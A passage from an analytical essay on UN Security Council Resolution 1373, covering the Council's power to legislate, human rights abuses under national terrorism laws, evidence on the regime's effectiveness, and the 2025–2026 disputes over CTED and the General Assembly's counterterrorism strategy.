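An emergency also doesn't obviously justify permanent rules. In 2004 Egypt argued that Council measures of this kind should last only until states had ratified a treaty. Talmon answers that an emergency explains why the Council acts but doesn't limit how long its rules may last. That answer was reasonable when hardly any state had joined the convention, but it is weaker now that nearly all have. Talmon adds that the resolution prevails over any later treaty that conflicts with it. Rules that fifteen governments wrote in a hurry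 can therefore outrank a treaty that all governments have negotiated, unless the Council repeals the resolution or at least approves the treaty.

### Can later acceptance supply the missing power?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice that shows how the parties understand a text. The International Court of Justice used the Council's practice in this way when it accepted that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, said that an international organisation's conduct can contribute to such practice if its member states support it.

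Talmon found widespread acceptance of 1373. When the Council discussed the resolution in January 2002, delegates from 37 states and the Palestinian observer spoke, and none objected to the Council legislating for all states. Even Mexico raised no objection, although it had complained that the Council exceeded its powers by creating war crimes tribunals. Greenstock, the CTC's first chairman, said in late 2001 that he was surprised by how receptive governments were.

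Musmeci gives this silence less weight. Governments had no chance to object before the vote, and few wanted to in the months after September 11. Still, their silence has some value as evidence, because governments were willing to criticise the Council's use of Chapter VII when they disliked the result. Many protested in 2002 and 2003 about the resolutions on the International Criminal Court, partly because the Council had not identified a threat to the peace.

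The table shows how governments reacted to the main legislative resolutions, as reported by Talmon and Musmeci.

| Resolution | Support for the draft | Objections to the Council legislating |
|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | Written by the United States, with no open debate before the vote | None in the January 2002 debate |
| 1540 (2004) | Sponsored by Council members, with an open debate before the vote | Several, including from India, Indonesia, Iran and Egypt |
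| 2178 (2014) | More than 100 states | None |
| 2396 (2017) | 66 sponsors | None, though Egypt complained of "new and costly obligations" |
| 2462 (2019) | 69 sponsors | None |

Hinojosa-Martínez concludes that the Council has a legislative capacity. Musmeci thinks that the Charter originally gave the Council no such power, but that the support since 2014 now allows Article 41 to cover general duties on terrorism. He does not extend this to other subjects, because so many governments objected to Resolution 1540.

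Compliance alone would be weak evidence for either conclusion. A government may pass a terrorism law because it believes the Council can require one, because it wants the law anyway, or because it fears being put on FATF's grey list. Sponsoring a resolution is stronger evidence, since no government has to do it. Musmeci suspects that some governments welcome these resolutions because vague definitions of terrorism help them act against their critics. Their agreement still counts in law, but that motive would make the wide support less reassuring.

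Interpreting the Charter is also different from changing it, for which Article 108 requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. If later practice clarified what Article 41 had always meant, Resolution 1373 was lawful from the start. But the practice may have given the article a new meaning, in which case the Council's power to legislate dates from about 2014 and it probably lacked that power in 2001.

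The second account fits the history better, because little practice before 2001 suggested that the Council could legislate. But the court's ruling on abstentions shows that judges may uphold a reading well beyond the literal text once states have accepted it for long enough. The argument from acceptance is therefore a fairly strong defence of the counterterrorism duties in force today, but a weak defence of the Council's action in September 2001.

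### Why no court can strike the resolution down

Only states can be parties to a lawsuit at the International Court of Justice, so nobody can sue the Council there. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on Resolution 1373 but never has. The Council could also ask, but has little reason to invite a challenge to its own work. An advisory opinion would not be binding, and Galloway notes that the court has no authority to quash a resolution.

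The court has still examined Council decisions when a case required it. In a 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs, it said that each UN organ must determine its own jurisdiction, at least at first. In its 1971 Namibia opinion, it said it had no power of judicial review, but then considered whether the Council's resolution was valid.

In 1992 Libya sued the United Kingdom and the United States over the Lockerbie bombing, relying on an aviation treaty. The court held provisionally that the Council's orders to Libya prevailed over the treaty. Galloway thinks the judges' separate opinions suggest that many of them would review a resolution's legality in a dispute between states. The parties dropped the case in 2003, before the court had to decide that question. Even a final ruling against a resolution would have bound only the states in that case.

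Judges also disagree about what they could review. In the Lockerbie case, Judge Weeramantry thought that the Council alone decides whether a threat to the peace exists. Galloway accepts this but wants the court to check whether the Council's response is proportionate. That approach would suit Resolution 1373, because few people doubt that terrorism can threaten peace, but the duties it imposes can reasonably be disputed. National and regional courts can set aside only their own governments' measures, as the EU's court did for Kadi.

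### Binding without a legislative power?

Sijie Wang, a legal scholar in Shanghai, rejects the idea that the Council has gained legislative power, but tries to explain why states still treat these resolutions as binding. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) argues that legislative resolutions are not a direct source of international law under the International Court's statute, which lists treaties and custom but not Council resolutions. In Wang's view, they are binding as acts of *détournement de pouvoir*, a term from French administrative law for using a power for a purpose other than its intended one. On this account, the Council misused a power it had under Chapter VII, so it did not act ultra vires.

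Wang's position matches the behavior of many governments, which carry out Resolution 1373 while denying that the Council can legislate whenever it likes. But the two halves of the position are hard to reconcile. A French court can annul an act for this kind of misuse, but no court can annul a Council resolution, so Resolution 1373 remains binding by default. Another legislative resolution would bind states for the same reason, and the Council would then have in practice the power that Wang says it lacks.

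The label also fits poorly because the Council adopted 1373 to suppress terrorism, which falls within its responsibility for peace, and Happold objects to the means it used. Article 25 contains the words "in accordance with the present Charter", so a government that accepted Wang's finding of misuse would have an argument for refusing to comply.

Musmeci's position is easier to defend, because the agreement of states both explains why the counterterrorism duties are binding and limits the Council's legislative power to counterterrorism. Wang argues more convincingly that political changes have made it harder for the Council to expand its legislative role. But Wang's claim that the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade is hard to reconcile with the binding orders of 2017 and 2019.

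### A lawful rule can still lack legitimacy

Gadi Ezra, writing in the journal *International Law Studies*, separates arguments about the Council's authority to legislate from arguments about whether it should, which concern legitimacy. A legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow its rules even when they dislike a particular one. Legitimacy matters a great deal for Resolution 1373 because the CTC can't punish a government that ignores the resolution.

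Critics usually complain of a "democratic deficit", since fifteen governments write rules for 193. Johnstone thinks a deficit of deliberation is the more useful complaint. A vote in the General Assembly would not necessarily be more democratic, because it would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, the same weight as India. Johnstone draws on theories of democracy in which rule-makers must give the people they bind reasons those people could accept. The Council did badly by this standard in 2001, when no member explained its vote.

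The remedy is therefore more deliberation, which would not require amending the Charter. The Council can publish its reasons and let other governments and outside experts challenge a draft before the vote. Deliberation is also more realistic than taking away the veto, which the permanent members would have to agree to. But it guarantees only a hearing, and a permanent member can still ignore the views of the 178 governments outside the Council.

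In 2008 Johnstone warned that the regimes under Resolutions 1267, 1373 and 1540 were at risk of collapsing, but none has. The Council reformed the 1267 list considerably after Kadi's court victory, which may have helped to save it. The 1373 system survived with much less change. Governments can evidently resent how the Council made a rule and still find the rule useful.

Talmon considers Council legislation acceptable only if it has a genuine link to international peace, treaties and custom are inadequate for the purpose, and the burden on states is not clearly out of proportion to the aim. The Council may copy particular duties from a treaty, but as a rule it should not impose a whole treaty, because much of the text will be administrative detail unrelated to peace.

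Talmon also argues that every state has a right to be heard before the Council legislates. Under Article 31, a UN member outside the Council may join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that member's interests "specially affected". Talmon says that legislation specially affects every state, so the Council must invite any state that wants to speak. This stretches the phrase, which seems intended to single out some states. Still, hearing every state would be a modest political condition, because the Council could hold an open debate in a day or two.

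Resolution 1373 has a clear link to peace, and its supporters can make a fair case that it was necessary, but it fails the condition about hearing other states. The Council did better in 2004, when it held an open debate before voting on Resolution 1540. In 2014, 2017 and 2019 it gathered many sponsors, but according to Musmeci it held the formal debates after the votes. Sponsors can see a text in advance and may help to draft it, but a government with doubts is less likely to sponsor it, so the Council may hear that government's objections only after the vote, too late to change the text.

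Musmeci adds that the Council should protect human rights, including fair procedures, and leave states some freedom in how they carry out their duties. In 2001 it left them so much freedom that each could write its own definition of terrorism, which made those rights harder to protect.

*Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), a symposium paper on the international law blog Opinio Juris, proposes that the Council legislate on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, because that field is well defined and closely tied to peace. Terrorism is much less well defined, yet governments have objected less to the Council's legislation on terrorism than to its legislation on weapons.

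## What has the regime done to human rights and civil society?

Resolution 1373 ordered every government to punish terrorism but let each define it. This let governments jail their critics under laws they had an international duty to pass, and many have done so. It is harder to tell how many would have jailed the same people under other laws.

### India's Prevention of Terrorism Act

Indian ministers used the resolution to help pass a contested bill in Parliament. The Prevention of Terrorism Act (POTA) became law in March 2002. It let police hold suspects for up to 180 days without charge, and let courts accept confessions made to senior police officers, which ordinary Indian law does not allow. According to Galloway, the home minister, L. K. Advani, said that Resolution 1373 made passing the bill India's "duty to the international community". Ashok Mehta, a retired general, wrote that every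 state had to enact terrorism laws within 90 days, so POTA need not be a big political issue. He had misread the resolution, which gave states 90 days to report. An opponent of the bill also accepted that international law required it.

The resolution required India to legislate on terrorist financing, but it did not call for six months' detention without charge. India's reports to the CTC implied that the resolution required the country's terrorism laws, and the committee did not question such descriptions. Greenstock, its first chairman, said that monitoring compliance with human rights law was outside its mandate. A government could therefore get credit from the committee for passing a harsh law, and the harshness would not count against it.

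In 2004 an unofficial inquiry led by a former law minister, Ram Jethmalani, found that state governments had enforced India's Prevention of Terrorism Act (POTA) arbitrarily. It also found malicious prosecutions, and discrimination against religious minorities, tribal communities and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. India's Supreme Court had upheld the Act in December 2003, though it ruled that the crimes of supporting terrorists required intent. When Parliament debated repeal, some warned that repealing the Act might violate Resolution 1373, and one member said the UN had endorsed POTA. Parliament repealed the Act anyway in 2004 but moved much of it into an older statute. In 2008, after the attacks in Mumbai, it brought back detention for 180 days.

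Governments still cite outside approval to defend their terrorism laws. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer 2026) describes a debate at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026. Responding to a UN expert's criticism, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate said that FATF experts had worked closely on his country's terrorism law and confirmed that it complied with international law. But FATF assesses laws on illicit finance, so its approval is weak evidence that a law protects free speech or fair trials.

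### Ethiopia, Bahrain and El Salvador

Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009 treated disruption of a public service or serious damage to property as terrorism if it was done for a specified purpose. *In the Name of Security*, a survey of terrorism laws by Human Rights Watch (2012), warned that a peaceful march that held up traffic might qualify. In January 2012 a federal court convicted three journalists and two opposition politicians of conspiring to commit terrorist acts. The evidence was mainly online articles critical of the government and telephone calls about peaceful protests. The authorities denied all five a lawyer for three months and did not investigate allegations that officials had tortured two of the journalists. Ethiopia replaced the proclamation with a new law in 2020.

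Bahrain's 2006 counterterrorism law covers acts meant to disrupt public order or damage "national unity". In June 2011, four months after mass protests, a special military court convicted 21 opposition leaders of national security crimes that included terrorism. It sentenced eight of them to life in prison, partly under the 2006 law. The defendants' acts included making speeches about Bahrain's human rights record and calling for street protests. A civilian court then retried the case, and in January 2013 Bahrain's highest court upheld the sentences of 13 defendants.

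El Salvador's law, also from 2006, does not explicitly define terrorism. In 2007 the authorities used it against 13 people at a rally over water services, accusing them of blocking roads and throwing rocks at police. Throwing rocks at police is a crime almost everywhere, so prosecutors had little need for a terrorism law. Human Rights Watch found that such laws usually add special procedures and heavier sentences. After an international outcry, the attorney general asked a special terrorism court to drop the charges, and it did so in February 2008.

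### How common is the misuse?

Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised terrorism laws in the 11 years after September 2001, and it examined the laws of 130. At least 51 countries already had such laws before the attacks. More than 130 of the laws it examined used at least one vague term, such as "public order", without properly defining it, and five did not identify what counted as a terrorist act. But at least 15 governments, including Jamaica's, wrote in protection for peaceful dissent. Resolution 1373 therefore allowed governments to write careful laws but did not require them to.

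Vague laws do harm when prosecutors use them, so enforcement matters more than wording. *Hijacking Counterterrorism* (Cody 2012), a dissertation that used data compiled with Human Rights Watch, also reports figures that the Associated Press gathered from 64 countries. In the decade after the September 11 attacks, police in those countries made more than 110,000 arrests under terrorism laws, and courts convicted more than 35,000 people. These totals do not distinguish people who planned bombings from people who wrote articles. A handful of countries accounted for the vast majority of both arrests and convictions, and less democratic governments were more likely to use the laws.

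Some criticism of these laws comes from within the UN. Since 2005 a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who now reports to the Human Rights Council, has examined how counterterrorism affects human rights. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, an Irish law professor who held the post until late 2023, ran a global study in her last year. *Impact of counter-terrorism measures on civil society and civic space* (Ní Aoláin, 2023) drew on 13 regional consultations, two surveys, 110 written submissions (78 of them from civil society), and letters that UN human rights experts had sent to governments about individual cases and laws.

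About 62% of those letters concerned what Ní Aoláin calls judicial harassment, meaning the use of courts and investigations to wear down activists. Of the submissions to the study, 35% alleged arbitrary detention, 27% torture or other ill-treatment and 16% extrajudicial killing. These percentages measure how often contributors raised a problem, not how often it happens. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, and there might be no submissions from a country with no independent groups left. The study is better evidence that similar abuses occur in every region than of how many there are. It also found that courts in Honduras, India, Kenya, Niger and Tunisia had resisted by releasing or acquitting human rights defenders.

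### Would governments have done it anyway?

In 2009 the UN's human rights chief, Navi Pillay, said Resolution 1373 had had "a very serious negative impact on human rights". Testing that claim would require knowing what governments would have done without the resolution, and several already had long records of repression. Uzbekistan, for instance, has convicted thousands of Muslims for unapproved religious activity since the 1990s. After September 2001 it intensified the campaign and began describing it as part of the fight against global terrorism.

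Some standard examples of post-2001 abuse involve powers that predate the September 11 attacks. Human Rights Watch lists British police searches among abuses under laws passed after the attacks, but the power to conduct them came from the Terrorism Act 2000, which Parliament passed the year before. Between 2007 and 2011 police stopped and searched more than half a million people without reasonable suspicion, and none of those searches led to a conviction for terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in January 2010 that the searches violated the right to private life, and Parliament later repealed the power.

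*Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties* (Shor, Baccini and colleagues, 2017) is the best statistical test, covering 142 countries from 1976 to 2009. It examines whether countries that passed a terrorism law in one year scored worse the next year on freedom of expression, assembly, religion and movement, after allowing for terrorist attacks, wars, wealth, democracy and other factors. The scores come from a dataset based on the US State Department's annual human rights reports.

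Across all countries, freedom of expression got worse after a new counterterrorism law, but the combined score did not change by a statistically significant amount. The effect depended on how repressive a country already was. In the middle of the scale, a new law raised the odds of moving to the next worse score by 58% to 126%, depending on the starting point. This middle group included most of Latin America and Eastern Europe, along with Britain, Greece and Israel. There was no significant effect in the freest countries. In the most repressive ones, a new law was associated with slightly less repression, if anything, though most of those results were not significant. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar pattern for torture, political imprisonment and killings by the state.

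This makes sense if a law matters most where the government has some desire to silence opponents and the courts are strong enough to make it find a legal basis. A dictatorship can jail people without a new statute. Its rating may also have little room to fall, because the scale stops at "severely restricted". Shor and colleagues put most of the Middle East and East Africa in the most repressive group, which probably includes Bahrain and Ethiopia. So the cases campaigners cite most often may come from countries where the laws made the least difference.

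The study counts a narrow financing statute the same as a sweeping security law, and it ends in 2009. It also measures the effect of terrorism laws, not of Resolution 1373, so blaming the Council requires evidence that the resolution caused the laws. There is reasonable evidence that it did. *Why do They Legislate?* (Shor 2017) notes that global trends in terrorism laws do not follow trends in attacks, and Cody found that few of the countries that legislated after 2001 faced rising deaths from political violence. But governments also copy their neighbours and respond to American pressure. The Council probably increased the number of terrorism laws considerably, and those laws probably made repression worse in a large middle group of countries, but nobody has measured how much of that the Council caused.

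### Charities and their banks

In October 2001 FATF told governments that charities and other non-profits were particularly vulnerable to abuse by people who finance terrorism. Its rule on non-profits, now Recommendation 8, tells states to assess which of them are at risk and to match their measures to that risk. Ní Aoláin found that many governments instead presumed, without evidence, that the whole sector was dangerous. Most civil society groups in her study said that nobody had assessed the risk to non-profits in their country. By November 2021 FATF and its regional partners had rated only six of 118 countries fully compliant with Recommendation 8. Fully compliant is the top of four grades, so some of the others may have been close.

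Many states responded by restricting foreign money. Some forbid local groups to accept it, some tax it, and others make recipients register as "foreign agents" or get approval first. Even when these rules apply to every non-profit, they can do the most damage to groups that depend on donors abroad, such as those working for women or for ethnic and religious minorities. Governments have also used financing laws to dissolve organisations. Successful court challenges are rare, though Ní Aoláin mentions some in France and Nigeria.

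Banks can make it hard for charities to move money even where the government does not intend it. They fear the same fines that make them wary of grey-listed countries, and they may earn only a few dollars from wiring a small charity's money to Somalia. At every regional consultation for the study, participants described banks blocking or delaying transfers, closing accounts or refusing to open them. These problems can leave aid groups unable to pay the drivers who deliver food. Human Rights Watch has also warned that some laws against foreign fighters are broad enough to criminalize volunteers who deliver impartial aid or treat the wounded.

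FATF has changed its position substantially. In 2014 it told banks to judge customers case by case and not to drop whole categories. In 2016 it removed the statement that non-profits are particularly vulnerable. In November 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 again, telling states to apply focused and proportionate measures to the organisations at risk and to avoid disrupting legitimate work. Ní Aoláin praises FATF for consulting a coalition of non-profits, which she thinks the UN's counterterrorism bodies do badly. But the new wording does not repeal the laws that governments passed under the old one or change the fines that make banks cautious.

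In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, with 14 votes in favour and India abstaining, to stop UN asset freezes from blocking humanitarian aid. The resolution lets the UN, aid organisations that work with the UN and certain others provide money or goods needed for humanitarian aid without breaching a freeze. They can therefore pay a fee to a group on the 1267 list if a food delivery requires it. The exemption was due to lapse for that list after two years, but the Council made it permanent in December 2024 with Resolution 2761.

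The exemption addresses the criticism of the UN's lists fairly well, but it doesn't cover national designations, so paying the same fee may still be a crime if a state has designated the group under its own law. Aid workers could also face prosecution for supporting terrorism even where the asset freeze no longer applies. The Council has not ordered states to write the exemption into their own designation laws and criminal codes, though doing so could close much of this gap.

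### Data on every passenger

Resolution 2396 also affects people not suspected of terrorism, because it requires states to collect airline data on everyone who flies. The Security Council told states to respect human rights when they use passenger and biometric data, but set no limit on how long they may keep it. In March 2023, Ní Aoláin told the Human Rights Council that governments frequently use counterterrorism as cover for adopting highly intrusive technologies, according to a UN Geneva meeting summary (2023).

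The European Court of Justice supplied some of the missing limits in June 2022, when it ruled on the EU's directive on booking records. The court let governments keep every passenger's record for six months, but after that only if objective evidence suggests a risk of terrorism or serious crime. It also barred self-learning software that changes the screening criteria without human review. The ruling binds only EU members, while Resolution 2396 binds all 193 members of the UN. A traveller elsewhere may never learn that a computer flagged her at the border, so she couldn't challenge it even if a court would hear her case.

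### The Council's own safeguards

The Council began to answer its critics in January 2003, when it said in Resolution 1456 that states must ensure that any measure against terrorism complies with international law, "in particular international human rights, refugee, and humanitarian law". Later counterterrorism resolutions repeat the point. States already had those duties under treaty and custom, but after 2003 a minister in Advani's position could no longer plausibly say that the Council required an abusive law, and a judge could cite the Council's own words against him. However, the statement did not define terrorism, and the Council attached no consequence to ignoring it.

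CTED has gone further on human rights than the CTC did in Greenstock's time. It appointed a human rights adviser in 2005, though the adviser could not advise the CTC until 2006. CTED also helped to write the Madrid Guiding Principles of 2015 and a 2018 addendum, which encourage states to consider human rights alongside security measures, as Fink notes in the Global Observatory. Its experts now criticise loose definitions, as they did in Hungary. Since most visit reports stay confidential, an activist on trial usually cannot use that criticism in her defence. Ní Aoláin also complains that CTED does not explain how it assesses the effect of terrorism laws on civil society, and gives local groups too little notice of its visits.

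The UN also trains police and border forces, some of which commit abuses. Human rights due diligence means checking beforehand whether a force is likely to misuse the help, and withholding it or attaching conditions if so. Ní Aoláin found that UNOCT did not comply with the UN's existing due diligence standards. Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026) reports that such checks are still not standard practice. It cites a UNOCT project on "extremism" that Russia and Egypt fund, although many states object to that label as ill-defined and open to misuse. Staff and members of a coalition that campaigns on these issues helped write the article, but its criticism matches Ní Aoláin's.

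### Ben Saul's assessment

Ben Saul, the law professor who has criticised the missing definition, succeeded Ní Aoláin in November 2023. According to Geneva Academy's *From Rhetoric to Action* (2024), he said in his first report, presented in March 2024, that many of the violations his predecessors had identified over two decades had got worse. In a June 2026 interview, Baroni's *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, he said that older abuses continued "unabated". Years after Resolution 2664 and FATF's latest revision, he still counted among them financial rules that stifle civil society and obstruct aid in war zones. He also said that the terrorist threat had diminished in recent years and that the Council should stop adding repressive measures.

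Saul's job is to find violations, and he has no measure of how many there would have been without the safeguards, so they may have prevented some harm that nobody can count. But there is little sign that they have reversed the trend, and several governments in the Americas now apply the word "terrorist" to drug gangs. The United States has attacked boats that it says carry traffickers, and campaign groups told the Human Rights Council in March 2026 that the attacks had killed more than 150 people. No Security Council resolution calls for such attacks, and Saul considers them illegal.

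In January 2026 Saul proposed a model definition of terrorism for states to copy. It covers serious crimes in which the perpetrator intentionally kills or badly injures people or takes hostages, means to terrorise the public or coerce a government, and has a political or ideological aim. It exempts impartial aid, and protest that does not cause death or injury. The speeches in Bahrain and the articles in Ethiopia would clearly fall outside it.

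According to Fuhrer, many delegations welcomed the idea of a precise definition of terrorism but disagreed on its content. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation again wanted to exempt struggles against occupation. Some campaign groups replied that a better definition would not be enough, because terrorism laws also weaken the right to a fair trial. Their argument applies to Ethiopia, where a narrower definition would not have given the five defendants a lawyer.

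The General Assembly had a chance to strengthen the safeguards in mid-2026, when it reviewed its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy. *A House Divided* (Saul 2026) describes an American draft that would have cut passages on privacy, surveillance and human rights while keeping or expanding those on biometrics, watch lists and passenger data. The draft attracted little support, and on 1 July the Assembly voted 141 to 3 to keep the 2023 text, including its language on rights. Saul had published 17 recommendations for the review. When Baroni asked which one he would keep, he chose stronger due diligence by states, regional organisations and the UN. The adopted text made no substantive changes, including on due diligence.

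## Has the regime worked, and do states still agree on it?

The harm to human rights would be easier to justify if the regime had clearly made people safer, but nobody has shown that it has. "Worked" could mean that governments passed the laws the Council wanted, that they apply those laws, or that terrorists kill fewer people. There is good evidence on which laws governments passed, little on how they apply them, and almost none that shows whether the regime has reduced attacks.

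### Laws passed

The regime did very well at getting states to pass laws. The Terrorist Financing Convention had four parties on 11 September 2001 and now has 191. More than 140 countries passed or revised terrorism laws in the 11 years after the attacks. Governments had been writing terrorism treaties since 1963 but had never seen a comparable response.

Counting laws makes the regime look more successful than it is, though. Bahrain's repressive 2006 law and Jamaica's more careful 2005 Act count as one law each. A law can also exist for years without working properly. Jamaica had a procedure for freezing terrorist assets from 2005, but when FATF put the country on its grey list in 2020, Jamaica still had to make freezing faster.

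Since the Council ended CTED's global surveys in 2021, outsiders have struggled to tell how many states have built, for example, the required systems for analysing passenger data. The list of things to check has also grown. Fink, the former CTED official, counts more than 40 counterterrorism resolutions since Resolution 1373 in her Global Observatory article.

### Laws applied

The best evidence on enforcement is FATF's grades for how well each country's system works in practice. Nearly every state has agreed that terrorist financing is a crime, but in July 2025 FATF reported that 69% of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism. Some of these jurisdictions have very little terrorist financing to prosecute, but assessors are supposed to judge each one against the risks it faces, so a lack of trials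 alone shouldn't lead to a poor grade.

Prosecution figures are worse evidence, since there is no regular worldwide count. The Associated Press total of more than 35,000 convictions covers only about a third of the world's countries. A high number doesn't necessarily show success, since it can include convictions of journalists.

Frozen assets have a similar problem. UN monitors reported in 2002 that governments had frozen about $112 million in the first three months after the attacks, but only about $10 million more in the following eight. The slowdown could mean that governments had lost interest, that they had already frozen the money that was easiest to find, or that terrorists had moved theirs out of banks. The totals also include money that belonged to people like Kadi, whose listings did not survive review. The September 11 plot cost Al-Qaida only roughly half a million dollars, so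 a government could freeze $100 million and still miss the money for an attack.

More recent evidence suggests that terrorists do adapt. The United Nations (2026) reported that speakers at a Council meeting in February 2026 warned that Islamic State and its affiliates were making more use of cryptocurrencies. Controls on banks may have pushed them elsewhere, which would be a partial success for the resolution's financial orders. But many law-abiding people have also started using cryptocurrencies, so the increase may have other causes.

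### Attacks and deaths

In September 2026 the Council voiced concern about rising deaths from terrorism and its spread to new areas, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). In January 2025 it had already spoken of an "alarming increase", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025).

However, the Global Terrorism Index, a widely used annual count by an Australian think tank, recorded about 7,500 deaths in 2024, 13% fewer than the year before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the January 2025 statement, which was mainly about Africa. More than half of the deaths in the index were in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and the number of countries with at least one attack rose from 58 to 66. Saul said in June 2026 that the threat had diminished in recent years. Well-informed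 people therefore disagree even about whether the threat is growing or shrinking.

It is hard to judge whether the regime has worked, partly because Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism. Someone who counts insurgents' attacks on soldiers as terrorism will record far more deaths than someone who counts only attacks on civilians, and the resolution permits either choice.

UN reporting on Islamic State is also mixed. The Secretary-General's report of early 2026 found that the threat from the group had intensified, according to the United Nations' *CTED and UNOCT jointly brief the Security Council* (2026). Presenting the next report that August, a UN official told the Council that sustained operations had disrupted the group's senior leaders and made it harder for them to direct attacks centrally. She added that the group was more dispersed but still resilient (United Nations, 2026). The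 disruption of the group's leaders is weak evidence for Resolution 1373, because the resolution orders states to pass laws, freeze money and control borders, and does not order operations against a group's commanders.

The main problem is that nobody knows how many people terrorists would have killed without the resolution, and better figures would not solve it. The Council bound every state on the same night, so there are no exempt countries to use as a comparison. A researcher could compare states that legislated early, such as Canada, with those that took years, such as Jamaica. But governments may legislate early because they expect attacks or because they have more lawyers and police, and either would distort the comparison.

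Other causes also had much larger effects than any financing law could. Islamic State's forerunner flourished in Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003, and the group later expanded in Syria's civil war. It would be wrong to blame the resolution for the deaths that followed or to credit it with their decline when Islamic State lost its territory.

Defenders of post-2001 counterterrorism often point out that nobody has repeated the September 11 attacks on the United States. In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Hoffman (2025) warned against treating that record as proof that American security is infallible. He considers the 2004 intelligence reforms necessary and consequential, but doubts that September 11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure. The president's August 2001 briefing, which said that bin Laden was determined to strike the United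 States, was the 36th such warning. If Hoffman is right, the duty in Resolution 1373 to warn other states of coming attacks would help only when the government receiving the warning acts on it.

It is still plausible that the resolution has prevented some attacks, particularly by making it easier for police and prosecutors in different countries to work together, but there is no good estimate of how many. If a would-be bomber gives up because he cannot open a bank account or cross a border, his plot will not appear in any dataset.

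### What 500 people thought of it

The Securing the Future Initiative approached the question differently, by asking people who work with the regime or live with its effects. It consulted more than 500 people from governments, universities, civil society, and regional and international organisations. Fink summarises its findings in the Global Observatory:

- Counterterrorism policy was often disconnected from local conditions.
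- Governments and the UN favoured security measures over prevention.
- States that wanted to manage the threat but lacked the means had to do too much with too little support.
- Regional priorities received little attention, particularly Africa's.

People working on development and conflict also feared that counterterrorism was drawing money away from their fields. Many thought it took up too much of the Council's attention because it mattered most to the permanent members.

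The participants were not a random sample, and some compete with counterterrorism programmes for funds. Their opinions also can't show whether attacks fell. But the finding about weak states fits the other evidence. Samoa was willing to comply but short of staff, and deaths from terrorism are now concentrated in a region where several governments cannot control their own countryside. A new statute will do little in a district with no police or judges. The complaint about Africa is probably the most serious, because the regime has kept the priorities of 2001 while much of the violence has moved.

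Fink also reports that diminishing political attention, expertise and money have made it harder to help states carry out the resolution. CTED's expertise is of limited use if no donor pays to act on it.

### Renewing CTED

Council members still agree that the monitoring should continue. On 29 December 2025 they voted unanimously for Resolution 2810, which extended CTED's mandate to 5 January 2029 without changing its tasks.

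According to Security Council Report, members agreed from the outset to keep the mandate unchanged and disagreed only about its length. The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on counterterrorism, wanted it to end on 31 March 2028. The other 14 members preferred the usual four years. Thirteen of them objected to the American draft before the deadline for comments, and Pakistan joined them afterwards. The final text set an end date close to the midpoint between the two positions.

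This agreement was easy because it did not require governments to set priorities for CTED. Fink had argued before the vote that they should use the renewal to decide which of CTED's tasks mattered most. They had two decades of CTED assessments to draw on and faced an American campaign for deeper cuts to the UN budget. She dates the end of the Council's consensus on counterterrorism to 2021, and sees little appetite among states for making active use of the CTC. Yet in September 2021, Council members said they were "as united today as they were 20 years ago" in the United Nations' *Security Council Press Statement on Twentieth Anniversary of 11 September Terrorist Attacks* (2021).

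The unanimous vote of 2025 shows only that no Council member wanted to close CTED, so it doesn't refute Fink. Resolution 1373 itself never comes up for renewal, so governments can disagree about counterterrorism for years without weakening its legal force. But they can lose each other's cooperation, which most of the duties in paragraph 2 depend on.

### The General Assembly votes

Six months later, on 1 July 2026, the UN General Assembly failed to reach consensus on the ninth review of its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which is not binding but guides the work of UNOCT and other UN bodies. The Assembly had adopted the Strategy and every previous review by consensus. This time the United States called a vote and lost 140 to 3. Argentina and Israel also voted against the review, and Japan abstained.

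Japan's delegate later said the abstention was a technical error and that his country had meant to vote in favour, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. This is presumably why Saul gives the result as 141 to 3. The other 49 members did not vote.

They approved the text of the 2023 review with two paragraphs on COVID-19 removed. The 2023 review had also made few changes, so the last substantial update dates from 2021. The table, drawn from the United Nations account of the debate, shows what governments said about the 2026 text.

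| Government or group | Complaint |
|---|---|
| United States | Too long and out of date, with unnecessary references to gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals |
| Israel | Out of date and repetitive, with no modernisation of UN institutions |
| Argentina | None about the content; it voted against the text to draw attention to the importance of the review |
| Organization of Islamic Cooperation | No condemnation of violence against Muslims by racists and the far right |
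| European Union | Regretted the loss of consensus, but welcomed the text for protecting what states had already agreed |

The American complaint about length was fair, because the original strategy was seven pages long and the 2023 review was 28. But the short draft the United States circulated on 8 June also cut language on human rights, and Just Security reports that the draft got almost no support, even from Washington's usual allies. Just Security also suggests that a delegation more willing to build coalitions might have won some of the streamlining it wanted.

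The process had been in trouble before then. In the October before a review, the Assembly's president normally appoints two ambassadors to lead the talks. This time the ambassadors, from Finland and Morocco, took up the job only at the end of January. Governments then proposed editing nearly all of the text's 180 paragraphs and adding about 30 new ones, on subjects including organised crime, hate speech and gaming.

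According to Saul, governments no longer agreed on what the review was for. Some wanted new measures on technology, financing and borders. Others wanted the text to deal with hate speech, extremism and separatism, or to give more weight to human rights. The loss of consensus troubles Saul, partly because language that everyone had considered settled became open to negotiation. But he also thinks the result showed how resilient the existing commitments are, and he calls keeping them a significant achievement.

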